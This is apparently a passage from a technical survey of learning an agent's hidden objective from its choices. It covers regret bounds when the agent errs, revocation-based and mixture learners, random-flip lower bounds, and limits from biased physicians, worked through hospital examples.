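With α = R/(3√d), the last term is (9/8)R², and dividing by α gives Σ ρ_t ≤ (51/8)R√d, which is below 6.4R√d. For recommendations with R = 1 and actions of length at most 1, the regret is below 13√d. With 100 attributes, this bound is 130, compared with about 2,080 for the earlier algorithm.

The proof also shows why the learner must revoke a stretch exactly at the edge. Revoking earlier would leave Δ too small for the refund to cover the overshoot, and revoking later could let the term 2γ_tΔa exceed the progress of the move. The learner also can't take the whole step before checking the slabs, because one step can carry the query past an edge by an arbitrarily large multiple of the slab's width.

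Colosseum, an AI system built on the language model Gemini 4, found the proof. Gupta and colleagues checked it and link to a verification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

### The cost of remembering stretches

Cai and colleagues' learner stores only a query and a matrix. A learner that revokes stretches must also store each active stretch and compute when the path will leave its slab. Up to t − 1 stretches can be active in round t, so the round can take on the order of td² + t²d operations. Over T rounds, the average is on the order of d² + Td operations per round. With 10 attributes and a million rounds, that average is about 10 million, compared with about 100 for the earlier algorithm.

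The learner can avoid most of this work by skipping the new stretch whenever s_t² is at most (t + 1)^(−4), because a step that short adds almost nothing to the overshoot. At most O(d log t) stretches are then active at once, and the average number of operations falls to O(d² log T), or on the order of 1,400 in the same example. The regret bound rises only from 6.375R√d to 6.41R√d. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a learner can reach O(R√d) with computation per round that is polynomial in d and independent of T.

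Another practical problem is that the proof relies on exact arithmetic. The refund exactly covers the cost, so rounding errors could break the proof. A version with lighter stretches and wider slabs leaves room for rounding and has a bound of 21R√d.

### When replies point the wrong way

Suppose some ρ_t are negative, and let N be the sum of their absolute values. The proof uses the sign of ρ_t only in the terms proportional to it. For a false reply, the move now adds 2α|ρ_t| to the squared distance instead of subtracting it, and the term 2γ_tΔa can add another α|ρ_t|. The other steps don't change. A false reply therefore costs at most three times as much as a true reply of the same size gains, and the positive ρ_t sum to at most

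6.4R√d + 3N.

Gupta and colleagues state this result as O(R√d + N) and give only the step that changes. The value of α does not depend on N, so the learner doesn't need an upper bound on the errors.

In the one-attribute example where the earlier query got stuck, the opponent replies −1 in the first 13 rounds, although w* = 1, and then answers truthfully. With revocation and α = 1/3, the false replies move the query to −2.6, farther than before. But as the query returns, it leaves the slabs of old stretches and speeds up again. It passes w* after 27 true replies, with a total loss of about 55. The bound is 100, because the violation total N is about 31.

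For recommendations with R = 1, this gives R_obs ≤ 13√d + 6N. Each mistake adds at most 1 to N, because the recommendation is best under the estimate, so ⟨ŵ_t, v_t⟩ ≤ 0. With C mistakes, R_obs ≤ 13√d + 6C and R* ≤ 13√d + 8C, regardless of the horizon.

### Errors between similar actions

These bounds can be poor when the physician often confuses two nearly identical treatments, because dividing δ_t by its small length makes a trivial mistake count as a serious violation.

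In the earlier example with two very weak treatments, a mistake with a gap of 0.002 gave a violation of 0.13 instead of 0.0019. After 10,000 such mistakes, D_T would be only 20, but N would be about 1,300, making the error term 6N about 7,800.

Sakaue divides δ_t by a fixed upper bound G on the distance between any two actions on the same menu. The replies then have length at most 1 instead of exactly 1, which is enough for the proof of Gupta and colleagues. Small differences now produce small replies, and the violations sum to N_T/G, where N_T is the violation total without normalization. If w* has length at most R, the bound becomes

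R_obs ≤ 6.4GR√d + 2N_T.

For actions of length at most 1, G is 2 and the learner uses half of δ_t as its reply. With R = 1, this leaves the error-free bound at 13√d. In the example with 10,000 small mistakes, the error term falls from about 7,800 to 38. Since N_T ≤ D_T, the bound also gives R_obs ≤ 13√d + 2D_T and R* ≤ 13√d + 3D_T.

### Making true and false replies count almost equally

The bound on R_obs is still linear in the errors, whereas the bounds for MetaGrad and CoRectron grow with √D_T. Sakaue's preprint of November 2026 combines revocation with a square-root bound. Its setting is general online convex optimization, where a learner repeatedly picks a point from a convex set, incurs a convex loss, and sees only a slope of the loss at that point. In our problem, the point is ŵ_t, the loss is the suboptimality loss, and the slope is −δ_t.

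Sakaue's learner finds its next point by minimizing the sum of the past linear losses and a set of quadratic penalties. Each penalty grows as the point moves along one direction away from where it was when the learner added the penalty. To revoke a penalty, the learner replaces it with its tangent at the current point. The tangent has the same value and slope there, so the minimizer doesn't move, but the tangent has no curvature, so it no longer shortens later steps. The learner then projects the point onto the set of possible objectives, whereas the queries of Gupta and colleagues may fall outside this set.

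A number ε between 0 and 1 controls how heavy the penalties are. If w* and all δ_t have length at most 1, the method guarantees

2 Σ r_t − ε Σ |r_t| ≤ 20⌈√d⌉/ε,

where ⌈√d⌉ is √d rounded up. On the left, a positive r_t has a coefficient of 2 − ε, while a negative one has 2 + ε. At ε = 1, a violation counts three times as much as a correct comparison of the same size, just as in the proof of Gupta and colleagues. At ε = 0.1, it counts only about 1.1 times as much. A smaller ε means lighter penalties that last longer, so revoking one has less effect on the terms proportional to r_t.

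Since Σ |r_t| = Σ r_t + 2N_T, the guarantee implies

Σ r_t ≤ 20⌈√d⌉/ε + 2εN_T.

With 100 attributes and N_T = 10,000, this bound is 20,200 at ε = 1, 4,000 at ε = 0.1 and 20,200 at ε = 0.01. If the best ε lies in the allowed range, the bound is of order d^(1/4) √N_T.

### Mixing learners with different settings

The best ε depends on N_T, which is unknown, so Sakaue runs several copies with different values of ε. Copy i starts in round 2^i with ε_i = 2^(−i)/8, so about 20 copies are running after a million rounds. Copies with very small ε can start late because they are useful only if N_T is large, and N_T cannot become large in a few rounds. The loss before copy i starts is also at most of order 2^i, which the copy's bound already allows.

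The shared estimate ŵ_t is a weighted average of the copies' estimates, and all copies learn from the one recommendation it produces. Each copy receives the slope scaled down slightly if its estimate would have done better than the average under the round's linear loss, and scaled up slightly if it would have done worse. This correction lets us compare the average with a copy, and that copy with w*, without losing the advantage of a small ε.

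Giving all copies equal initial weight would add a factor of log log T to part of the bound. Sakaue instead arranges the copies in a chain. The first choice is between copy 0 and all later copies, the next is between copy 1 and the rest, and so on. Reaching copy i adds a multiple of 1/ε_0 + 1/ε_1 + … + 1/ε_i to the bound. Each term is twice the one before, so the sum is less than 2/ε_i and the bound no longer depends on T.

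The result is Σ r_t = O(√d + d^(1/4) √N_T) for bounded menus and a w* of length at most 1. Since R_obs ≤ Σ r_t and N_T ≤ D_T, this gives

R_obs = O(√d + d^(1/4) √D_T).

The bound does not contain T, but its constants matter. The table assumes 10 attributes, a million rounds, a w* of length at most 1, and actions at most 1 apart. The last column is for a single copy with the best ε, because Sakaue's theorem does not give the constant for the mixture.

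| D_T | CoRectron | Gupta and colleagues | Sakaue, best ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 122 | 20 | 80 |
| 100 | 258 | 220 | 253 |
| 1,000 | 552 | 2,020 | 800 |
| 10,000 | 1,480 | 20,020 | 2,530 |

CoRectron has the lowest bound once the errors are substantial, although the bound grows with log T. For D_T = 1,000, it exceeds the value in the last column only after about three billion rounds. CoRectron is also simpler, because it needs only one copy and no projection. The new method's bound grows more slowly, but these numbers do not show that the method would do better in a hospital.

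### Weights that add up to one

Often no attribute has a negative weight and the weights add up to 1, so each weight is a share of the total importance. The set of such vectors is called the probability simplex, and on it Sakaue's method has the bound

R_obs = O(G log(d + 1) + √(G · D_T · log(d + 1))).

In the general bound, √d measures the size of the set of possible objectives. Sakaue measures this size by taking a random vector whose entries can occasionally be large and averaging its largest inner product with any vector in the set. In the unit ball, the vector that points in the same direction as the random one gives the largest inner product, which equals the random vector's length and is of order √d. In the simplex, the largest inner product comes from putting all the weight on the random vector's largest entry, which is only of order log d. With 1,000 attributes, √d is about 32 and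 log(d + 1) is about 7.

For R*, the identity R* = D_T + R_obs gives

R* ≤ D_T + O(G log(d + 1) + √(G · D_T · log(d + 1))).

The coefficient of the first D_T is exactly 1, so once D_T is much larger than G log d, the learner's total loss against the best actions is at most slightly more than the agent's own. A resident who learns from a very fallible physician therefore does at most slightly worse than that physician. Under the linear bound R* ≤ 13√d + 3D_T, the resident could still lose three times as much as the physician.

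### Comparison with the ranking method

For M-convex menus, the ranking method of Oki and Sakaue has regret O((C + 1) d log d). This bound isn't directly comparable with O(√d + C) because the two results normalize utilities differently. Oki and Sakaue assume only that the loss in each round is at most a constant. The revocation bounds also depend on the length of w* and the distance between actions, and the learner must know upper limits on both.

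Suppose that in each round the physician chooses between two people on duty, drawn from a staff of 20. In one hospital, the values of the staff are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and any two people can be on duty together. In another, each person's value is 1 higher than that of the next person in the ranking, but only neighbours in the ranking are on duty together. In both hospitals, the physician can lose at most 1 in value per round by choosing the worse person.

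All teams are the same size, so subtracting the average value from every entry of w* doesn't change any comparison. After the subtraction, w* has length about 1.36 in the first hospital and 25.8 in the second. The table shows the bounds on R_obs, using 6.4GR√d + 2C with G = √2 for revocation.

| Mistakes | Ranking, either hospital | Revocation, values from 0 to 1 | Revocation, values 1 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
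| 0 | 92 | 55 | 1,040 |
| 5 | 557 | 65 | 1,050 |
| 20 | 1,952 | 95 | 1,080 |

The ranking method uses only the order of the values, so a wide spread between the best and worst staff doesn't affect its bound. But a mistake can make it rebuild the whole order, while the revocation bound increases by only 2. In the second hospital, revocation has the lower bound after 11 mistakes.

### Random errors in contextual search

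All these bounds hold even if the errors come at the worst possible time. Sakaue shows that purely random errors can do far less harm in contextual search. Suppose each answer, "too high" or "too low", is false with probability p < 1/2, independently of the others.

Let κ = 1 − 2p, the probability of a true answer minus that of a false one. If w* and the observed vectors have length at most 1, the expected sum of the absolute errors is

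Θ(√d/κ²),

meaning that the best possible bound is of this order. It does not grow with the number of rounds, although the number of false answers does. If 10% of the answers are false, a million rounds contain about 100,000 of them, but 1/κ² is only about 1.6. It rises to 25 if 40% are false and to 2,500 if 49% are.

The guarantee for a fixed ε gives a short proof if the learner knows κ. In each round, r_t is the absolute error with a positive sign if the answer is true and a negative sign if it is false. Its expected value is therefore κ times the absolute error. Let A be the expected sum of the absolute errors, and set ε = κ. Taking expectations in the guarantee gives

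2κA − κA ≤ 20⌈√d⌉/κ,

so A is at most 20⌈√d⌉/κ². The mixture of copies achieves the same order without knowing κ.

The linear bound of Gupta and colleagues is too weak for this argument. Each violation counts three times in it, so it gives (1 − p)A ≤ 6.4√d + 3pA, which limits A only if fewer than a quarter of the answers are false.

No learner can improve on √d/κ² by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Sakaue gives each of the d attributes a weight of 1/√d or −1/√d, with the sign chosen at random and hidden from the learner, and asks about each attribute about 1/(16κ²) times in a row. With so few answers, the learner cannot reliably identify the sign, and its average error is at least 1/(2√d) in every round. The total error over all attributes is therefore at least a constant multiple of √d/κ².

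The result also answers a question that Liu, Paes Leme and Schneider asked in 2021. Their bound for random flips did not depend on T either, but it grew with d²⁵, and they wanted a polynomial-time algorithm whose bound was polynomial in d.

An adversary that chooses when to give false answers can do much more damage than the same number of random false answers. As in the coin-flip example, it can make the early answers useless and force a loss proportional to their number. Random flips with p < 1/2 never cancel out the true answers in this way. They also do little harm when the learner's estimate is nearly right, because r_t is then close to zero whether the answer is true or false.

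Sakaue proves this result only for contextual search, and the argument doesn't carry over directly to observed actions. If the learner already recommends the best treatment, a correct choice by the physician matches the recommendation and leaves the estimate unchanged. Only the physician's mistakes then move the estimate, so correct choices can't offset them until the learner starts to recommend a worse treatment.

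## What no learner can infer

For an agent who never errs, the lowest regret any learner can guarantee is of order √d. The limit is stricter when the agent makes mistakes, because some records of choices fit two different objectives equally well. In those cases, neither more data nor more computation can show which objective is true.

### Why every learner loses √d

Sakaue proves the √d lower bound by adapting a construction from Sakaue and colleagues. The menu in round i again holds only e_i and −e_i, and a hidden coin flip sets the i-th weight of w* to 1/√d or −1/√d. The agent's earlier choices reveal only the first i − 1 signs, so any recommendation has an expected value of 0, even if the learner is improper or randomizes. The agent's action has a value of 1/√d, so the expected loss over d rounds is √d.

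Since √d is an average over all sign patterns, at least one fixed pattern gives the learner an expected regret of at least √d. Later rounds cannot reduce this regret, because the agent never errs and no term of the regret is negative. For any deterministic learner, some pattern makes all d recommendations wrong, which raises the regret to 2√d.

Each menu in this proof is flat, and the agent's choice from it reveals nothing about the other weights. Sakaue and colleagues used line segments and left open whether a similar bound holds for full-dimensional menus. A small change to the construction shows that it does. Let the i-th menu be the convex hull of ±e_i and the much shorter actions ±εe_j for every other j. In three dimensions this is an octahedron stretched along one axis. All weights have the same size, so the agent still takes e_i or −e_i, which reveals only the sign of the i-th weight.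 A learner that knows some of the other signs can gain at most ε/√d by recommending a short action, so its expected regret is at least (1 − ε)√d over the d menus.

Clear-cut choices don't remove the lower bound either. In their AISTATS paper, Sakaue and colleagues assume that the best action is better than every other action by at least Δ times the distance between them, and prove an upper bound on regret of order 1/Δ². The two-action menus satisfy this assumption with Δ = 1/√d, which makes the upper bound of order d.

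### Why some papers report d instead of √d

Regret is proportional to the length of the weight vector w* and to the size of the actions, so the same construction gives different lower bounds depending on how these are scaled. Dewasurendra sets every weight to 1 or −1, which gives w* a length of √d, and obtains a lower bound of order d. Cai and colleagues point out that rescaling this w* to length 1 gives a bound of √d/2.

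Sakaue and colleagues instead keep w* at length 1 but lengthen the actions, as in the lower bound for M-convex menus, and obtain d/4.

### Seeing the size of each loss would not help

The learner loses √d even when it can work out the loss from each recommendation. If it knows that every weight has size 1/√d, the agent's choice shows whether the loss was 0 or 2/√d. But the learner sees that choice only after it has made the recommendation, and the next menu concerns a different weight.

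Cai and colleagues show that a learner can also achieve √d if it sees its losses. In their query game, a learner that sees its loss ρ_t = ⟨w* − p_t, v_t⟩ after each reply v_t can calculate ⟨w*, v_t⟩ exactly. It then queries the shortest vector that fits all the values it has calculated so far.

1. This vector is the projection of w* onto the space spanned by the earlier replies. It agrees with w* in every direction in that space.
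2. A loss can therefore occur only if the reply has a component in a new direction. This can happen at most d times.
3. By Pythagoras' theorem, each loss reduces the squared distance to w* by at least ρ_t². If w* has length at most R, the squared losses add up to at most R².
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d losses whose squares add up to at most R² have a sum of at most R√d.

The lower bound for this game is also exactly R√d. Gupta and colleagues achieve a regret of 6.4R√d without seeing any losses, so hiding the losses raises the best possible regret by a factor of at most 6.4.

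### One record, two objectives

Now suppose two attending physicians share a login and take turns seeing patients. One has the objective w = (0.8, 0.6) and the other has w′ = (0.6, 0.8). The menu is always e1 = (1, 0) and e2 = (0, 1), so the record is e1, e2, e1, e2 and so on. The resident believes the record comes from one person who sometimes makes mistakes.

If w is the true objective, every choice of e2 is a mistake with a gap of 0.2. If w′ is true, the same holds for every choice of e1. Under either objective, half the choices are wrong and D_T is 0.1T.

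Each recommendation is right under one objective and loses 0.2 under the other. The resident's R* under w and under w′ therefore add up to 0.2T, so at least one is 0.1T or more. A compromise treatment such as (0.5, 0.5) would not help, because it loses 0.1 under both. The coin-flip example gave a similar linear limit, but its choices carried no information, whereas both physicians here choose deliberately and never make a mistake by their own standards.

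The same record places no such limit on R_obs. Subtracting D_T from each R* shows that the two values of R_obs add to zero. A resident who recommends each treatment half the time has R_obs = 0 under both objectives.

A low overall error rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the physicians disagree about only one patient in ten, and alternate between the two treatments for those patients. Then only 5% of all choices are mistakes, but the resident still cannot tell which treatment is better for those patients. Ruling this out requires assuming that mistakes are a minority of the choices on each kind of menu.

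### An agent with a consistent bias

Suppose there is only one physician, whose patients would be best served by w* = (0.8, 0.6). The physician overrates speed of recovery and always maximizes (0.6, 0.8). Every entry in the record is then e2, exactly as it would be if (0.6, 0.8) were the true objective and the physician never erred.

Methods that detect contradictions detect none here. The ranking graph has no cycle, and the set of objectives consistent with the choices never becomes empty. Cai and colleagues note that data can never distinguish between objectives that lead to the same choices. If the agent is biased, even objectives that would lead an optimal agent to different choices can produce the same observed choices.

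A good guarantee for agents who never err makes this worse. For two attributes, Gupta and colleagues bound regret by 13√2, or about 18, so their learner could recommend e1 at most 92 times if (0.6, 0.8) were the true objective. It receives the same record when the physician is biased, so it makes the same recommendations. After 1,000 patients, it has recommended e2 at least 908 times and lost at least 181 under w*.

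More generally, if a learner guarantees regret of at most B whenever the agent is optimal, its regret here must be at least 0.2T − B. Only information outside the record, such as patient outcomes, can reveal the bias. The bias is harmless if both objectives have the same best action on every menu that appears.

### Errors at a constant rate

The regret bounds in terms of C and D_T are most useful if the agent eventually stops making mistakes. A tired physician, for example, may keep making them. If every tenth choice is wrong, with a gap of 0.2, then C = 0.1T and D_T = 0.02T, and both grow without limit.

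The table shows the long-run average loss per patient that several bounds allow, assuming w* has length at most 1 and actions are at most 1 apart. For Gupta and colleagues, it uses the version of their bound that contains D_T.

| Bound | Average R_obs | Average R* |
|---|---|---|
| Dewasurendra, γ = 1/4 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Sakaue, November preprint | 0 | 0.02 |

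Terms that depend only on d disappear from these averages, so the factor in front of D_T determines the result. Sakaue's bound on R_obs grows only with √D_T, so its average tends to zero. The bound on R* then approaches the physician's own average loss of 0.02, which no learner can improve on in the worst case.

With 20 items, the ranking method is guaranteed to make at most 92 wrong recommendations between restarts, but each mistaken choice by the agent can cause a restart. If more than about one choice in 93 is wrong, the guarantee is empty because the bound on total wrong recommendations exceeds the number of rounds.

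Gradient descent's bound on R_obs can also be the smaller one at this error rate. With 100 attributes and a million patients, its bound is 2,000, while Sakaue's bound for a single copy with the best ε is about 5,700 because D_T is 20,000. At this dimension, Sakaue's bound is smaller only if the physician's average gap is below 0.0025.

### Using either regret as a guarantee

Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to rely on a resident who has watched a physician treat a million patients. If the resident learns by gradient descent, their average result is guaranteed to be at most 0.002 below the physician's. If the physician loses 0.02 per patient, the resident loses at most 0.022. But the same guarantee holds if the physician picks treatments at random, in which case the resident's recommendations may be no better than random.

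A bound on R* has the same problem because it contains D_T, which the hospital cannot calculate from the record. The hospital must assess the physician separately, perhaps by asking a panel to review a sample of cases. If the panel cannot determine the best treatment either, the hospital cannot use either bound to judge how well the patients are served.

Averages can also hide poor results for one group. Suppose half of the patients are adults and half are children. The physician makes a mistake with a gap of 0.2 for every second adult but makes none with children. A resident who treats every adult correctly gains an average of 0.1 per adult over the physician, and could lose 0.1 per child without raising R_obs above zero. R* would then be 0.05 per patient, the same as the physician's average loss. Both kinds of bound would allow this outcome.

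The hospital can prevent it by running a separate learner for each group. The learner for children then sees an agent who never makes mistakes, so its total loss is at most 13√d however many children it sees. But each learner has to start from nothing, even if the two groups have the same objective.

### When better actions are more likely

A learner can do much better than the agent given an assumption about how mistakes arise. Suppose the physician picks the better of e1 and e2 with probability 0.6, independently for each patient, and the gap is again 0.2. The expected D_T is then 0.08T.

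A resident who always recommends whichever treatment the physician has chosen more often soon stops making mistakes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent trials, the probability that the physician has not chosen the better treatment for a majority of the first n patients is at most e^(−0.02n). Summing over all n gives at most 51 expected wrong recommendations, so the expected R* stays below about 10 however many patients follow. The physician has lost about 80,000 after a million patients. Sakaue's bound for random flips in contextual search benefits from the same kind of assumption.

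Counting which action the agent chooses most often works only if the same menu of actions repeats. Otherwise the learner needs a formula that relates choices across different menus. In the logit model, which is common in economics, the agent chooses action x with probability proportional to exp(β⟨w*, x⟩), where ⟨w*, x⟩ is the action's value under the hidden objective w* and a larger β means fewer mistakes. If two actions differ in value by g, the odds in favour of the better one are e^(βg).

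Under this model, how often a physician makes mistakes reveals the relative sizes of the gaps in value between treatments. An optimal physician who always picks e1 reveals only that e1 is at least as good as e2. But if the physician picks e1 60% of the time, then βg is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the same physician picks the better of two other treatments 90% of the time, βg is about 2.2 for that pair, so the second gap is 5.4 times as large as the first. The learner still cannot separate β from the length of w*, but neither affects which action is best.

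### When the assumption is wrong

Suppose the physician picks the worse treatment 60% of the time, perhaps out of habit. The majority rule then settles on the worse treatment, while gradient descent, if it starts from a tie on this menu, always recommends whatever the physician chose for the previous patient. The table shows the long-run average loss relative to the better treatment.

| Physician picks the better treatment | Physician | Majority rule | Gradient descent |
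|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 40% of the time | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

If the assumption holds, the majority rule eliminates the loss, while gradient descent repeats the physician's mistakes at the same rate. If the assumption fails, the majority rule does worse than the physician and its R_obs grows in proportion to T, while gradient descent still matches the physician. A hospital that uses the majority rule gives up the guarantee on R_obs in return for a much smaller R* if the assumption holds.

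The logit model can fail even if the physician is always more likely to choose the better action. Suppose treatment e1 is worth 0.2 more than e2, and e3 is worth 0.1 more than e4. The physician is tired when choosing between e1 and e2 and picks e1 60% of the time, but is careful when choosing between e3 and e4 and picks e3 90% of the time. A resident who assumes the same β for both choices concludes that the gap between e3 and e4 is larger. The resident therefore recommends combining e2 with e3 over combining e1 with e4, which loses 0.1. More data from the original two choices would make the resident more confident in this mistake.

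### Noise in offline records

Researchers working with finished records often assume that the agent chose well but the measurements are noisy. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (Aswani, Shen and Siddiq, 2018) treats this as a problem of statistical inference. Because of the noise, there may be no objective that makes every observed solution optimal, so the method looks for one that fits well. The paper's two requirements as the data grow are risk consistency, which concerns the accuracy of predictions, and estimation consistency, which concerns the accuracy of the estimated parameters.

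Noise can average out over many records. Suppose the physician can choose any combination of two drugs within a disc of radius 1. If w* = (0.8, 0.6), the best combination is also (0.8, 0.6). The recorded amounts have independent errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, so a single record is a poor estimate of the best combination. The average of 900 records has a standard error of 0.01 in each amount.

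But if the instrument always reads the first amount 0.2 too low, the average approaches (0.6, 0.6). The resident then gives both attributes equal weight and recommends about (0.71, 0.71), which is worth 0.99 instead of 1. More records reduce the random error but not this loss of 0.01 per patient.

The offline guarantee in the AISTATS paper by Sakaue and colleagues assumes only that the records are drawn independently from one distribution, so it doesn't require a model of the mistakes. The learner averages its online estimates, as in the offline use of MetaGrad. The expected suboptimality loss of this average exceeds that of any fixed candidate, including w*, by at most O(1/√T).

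However, as in the earlier four-round example, the candidate with the smallest suboptimality loss may be one that makes the actions tie. In the example of the physician who picks e1 60% of the time, let the candidate weights be nonnegative and sum to 1. A candidate that ranks e1 above e2 by a has an expected suboptimality loss of 0.4a, and one that ranks e2 above e1 by a has a loss of 0.6a. The best candidate is therefore (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of zero, and it would still be the best if the physician picked e1 99% of the time. A logit fit to the same record would rank e1 first, but only because the logit model assumes the more frequent choice is better.
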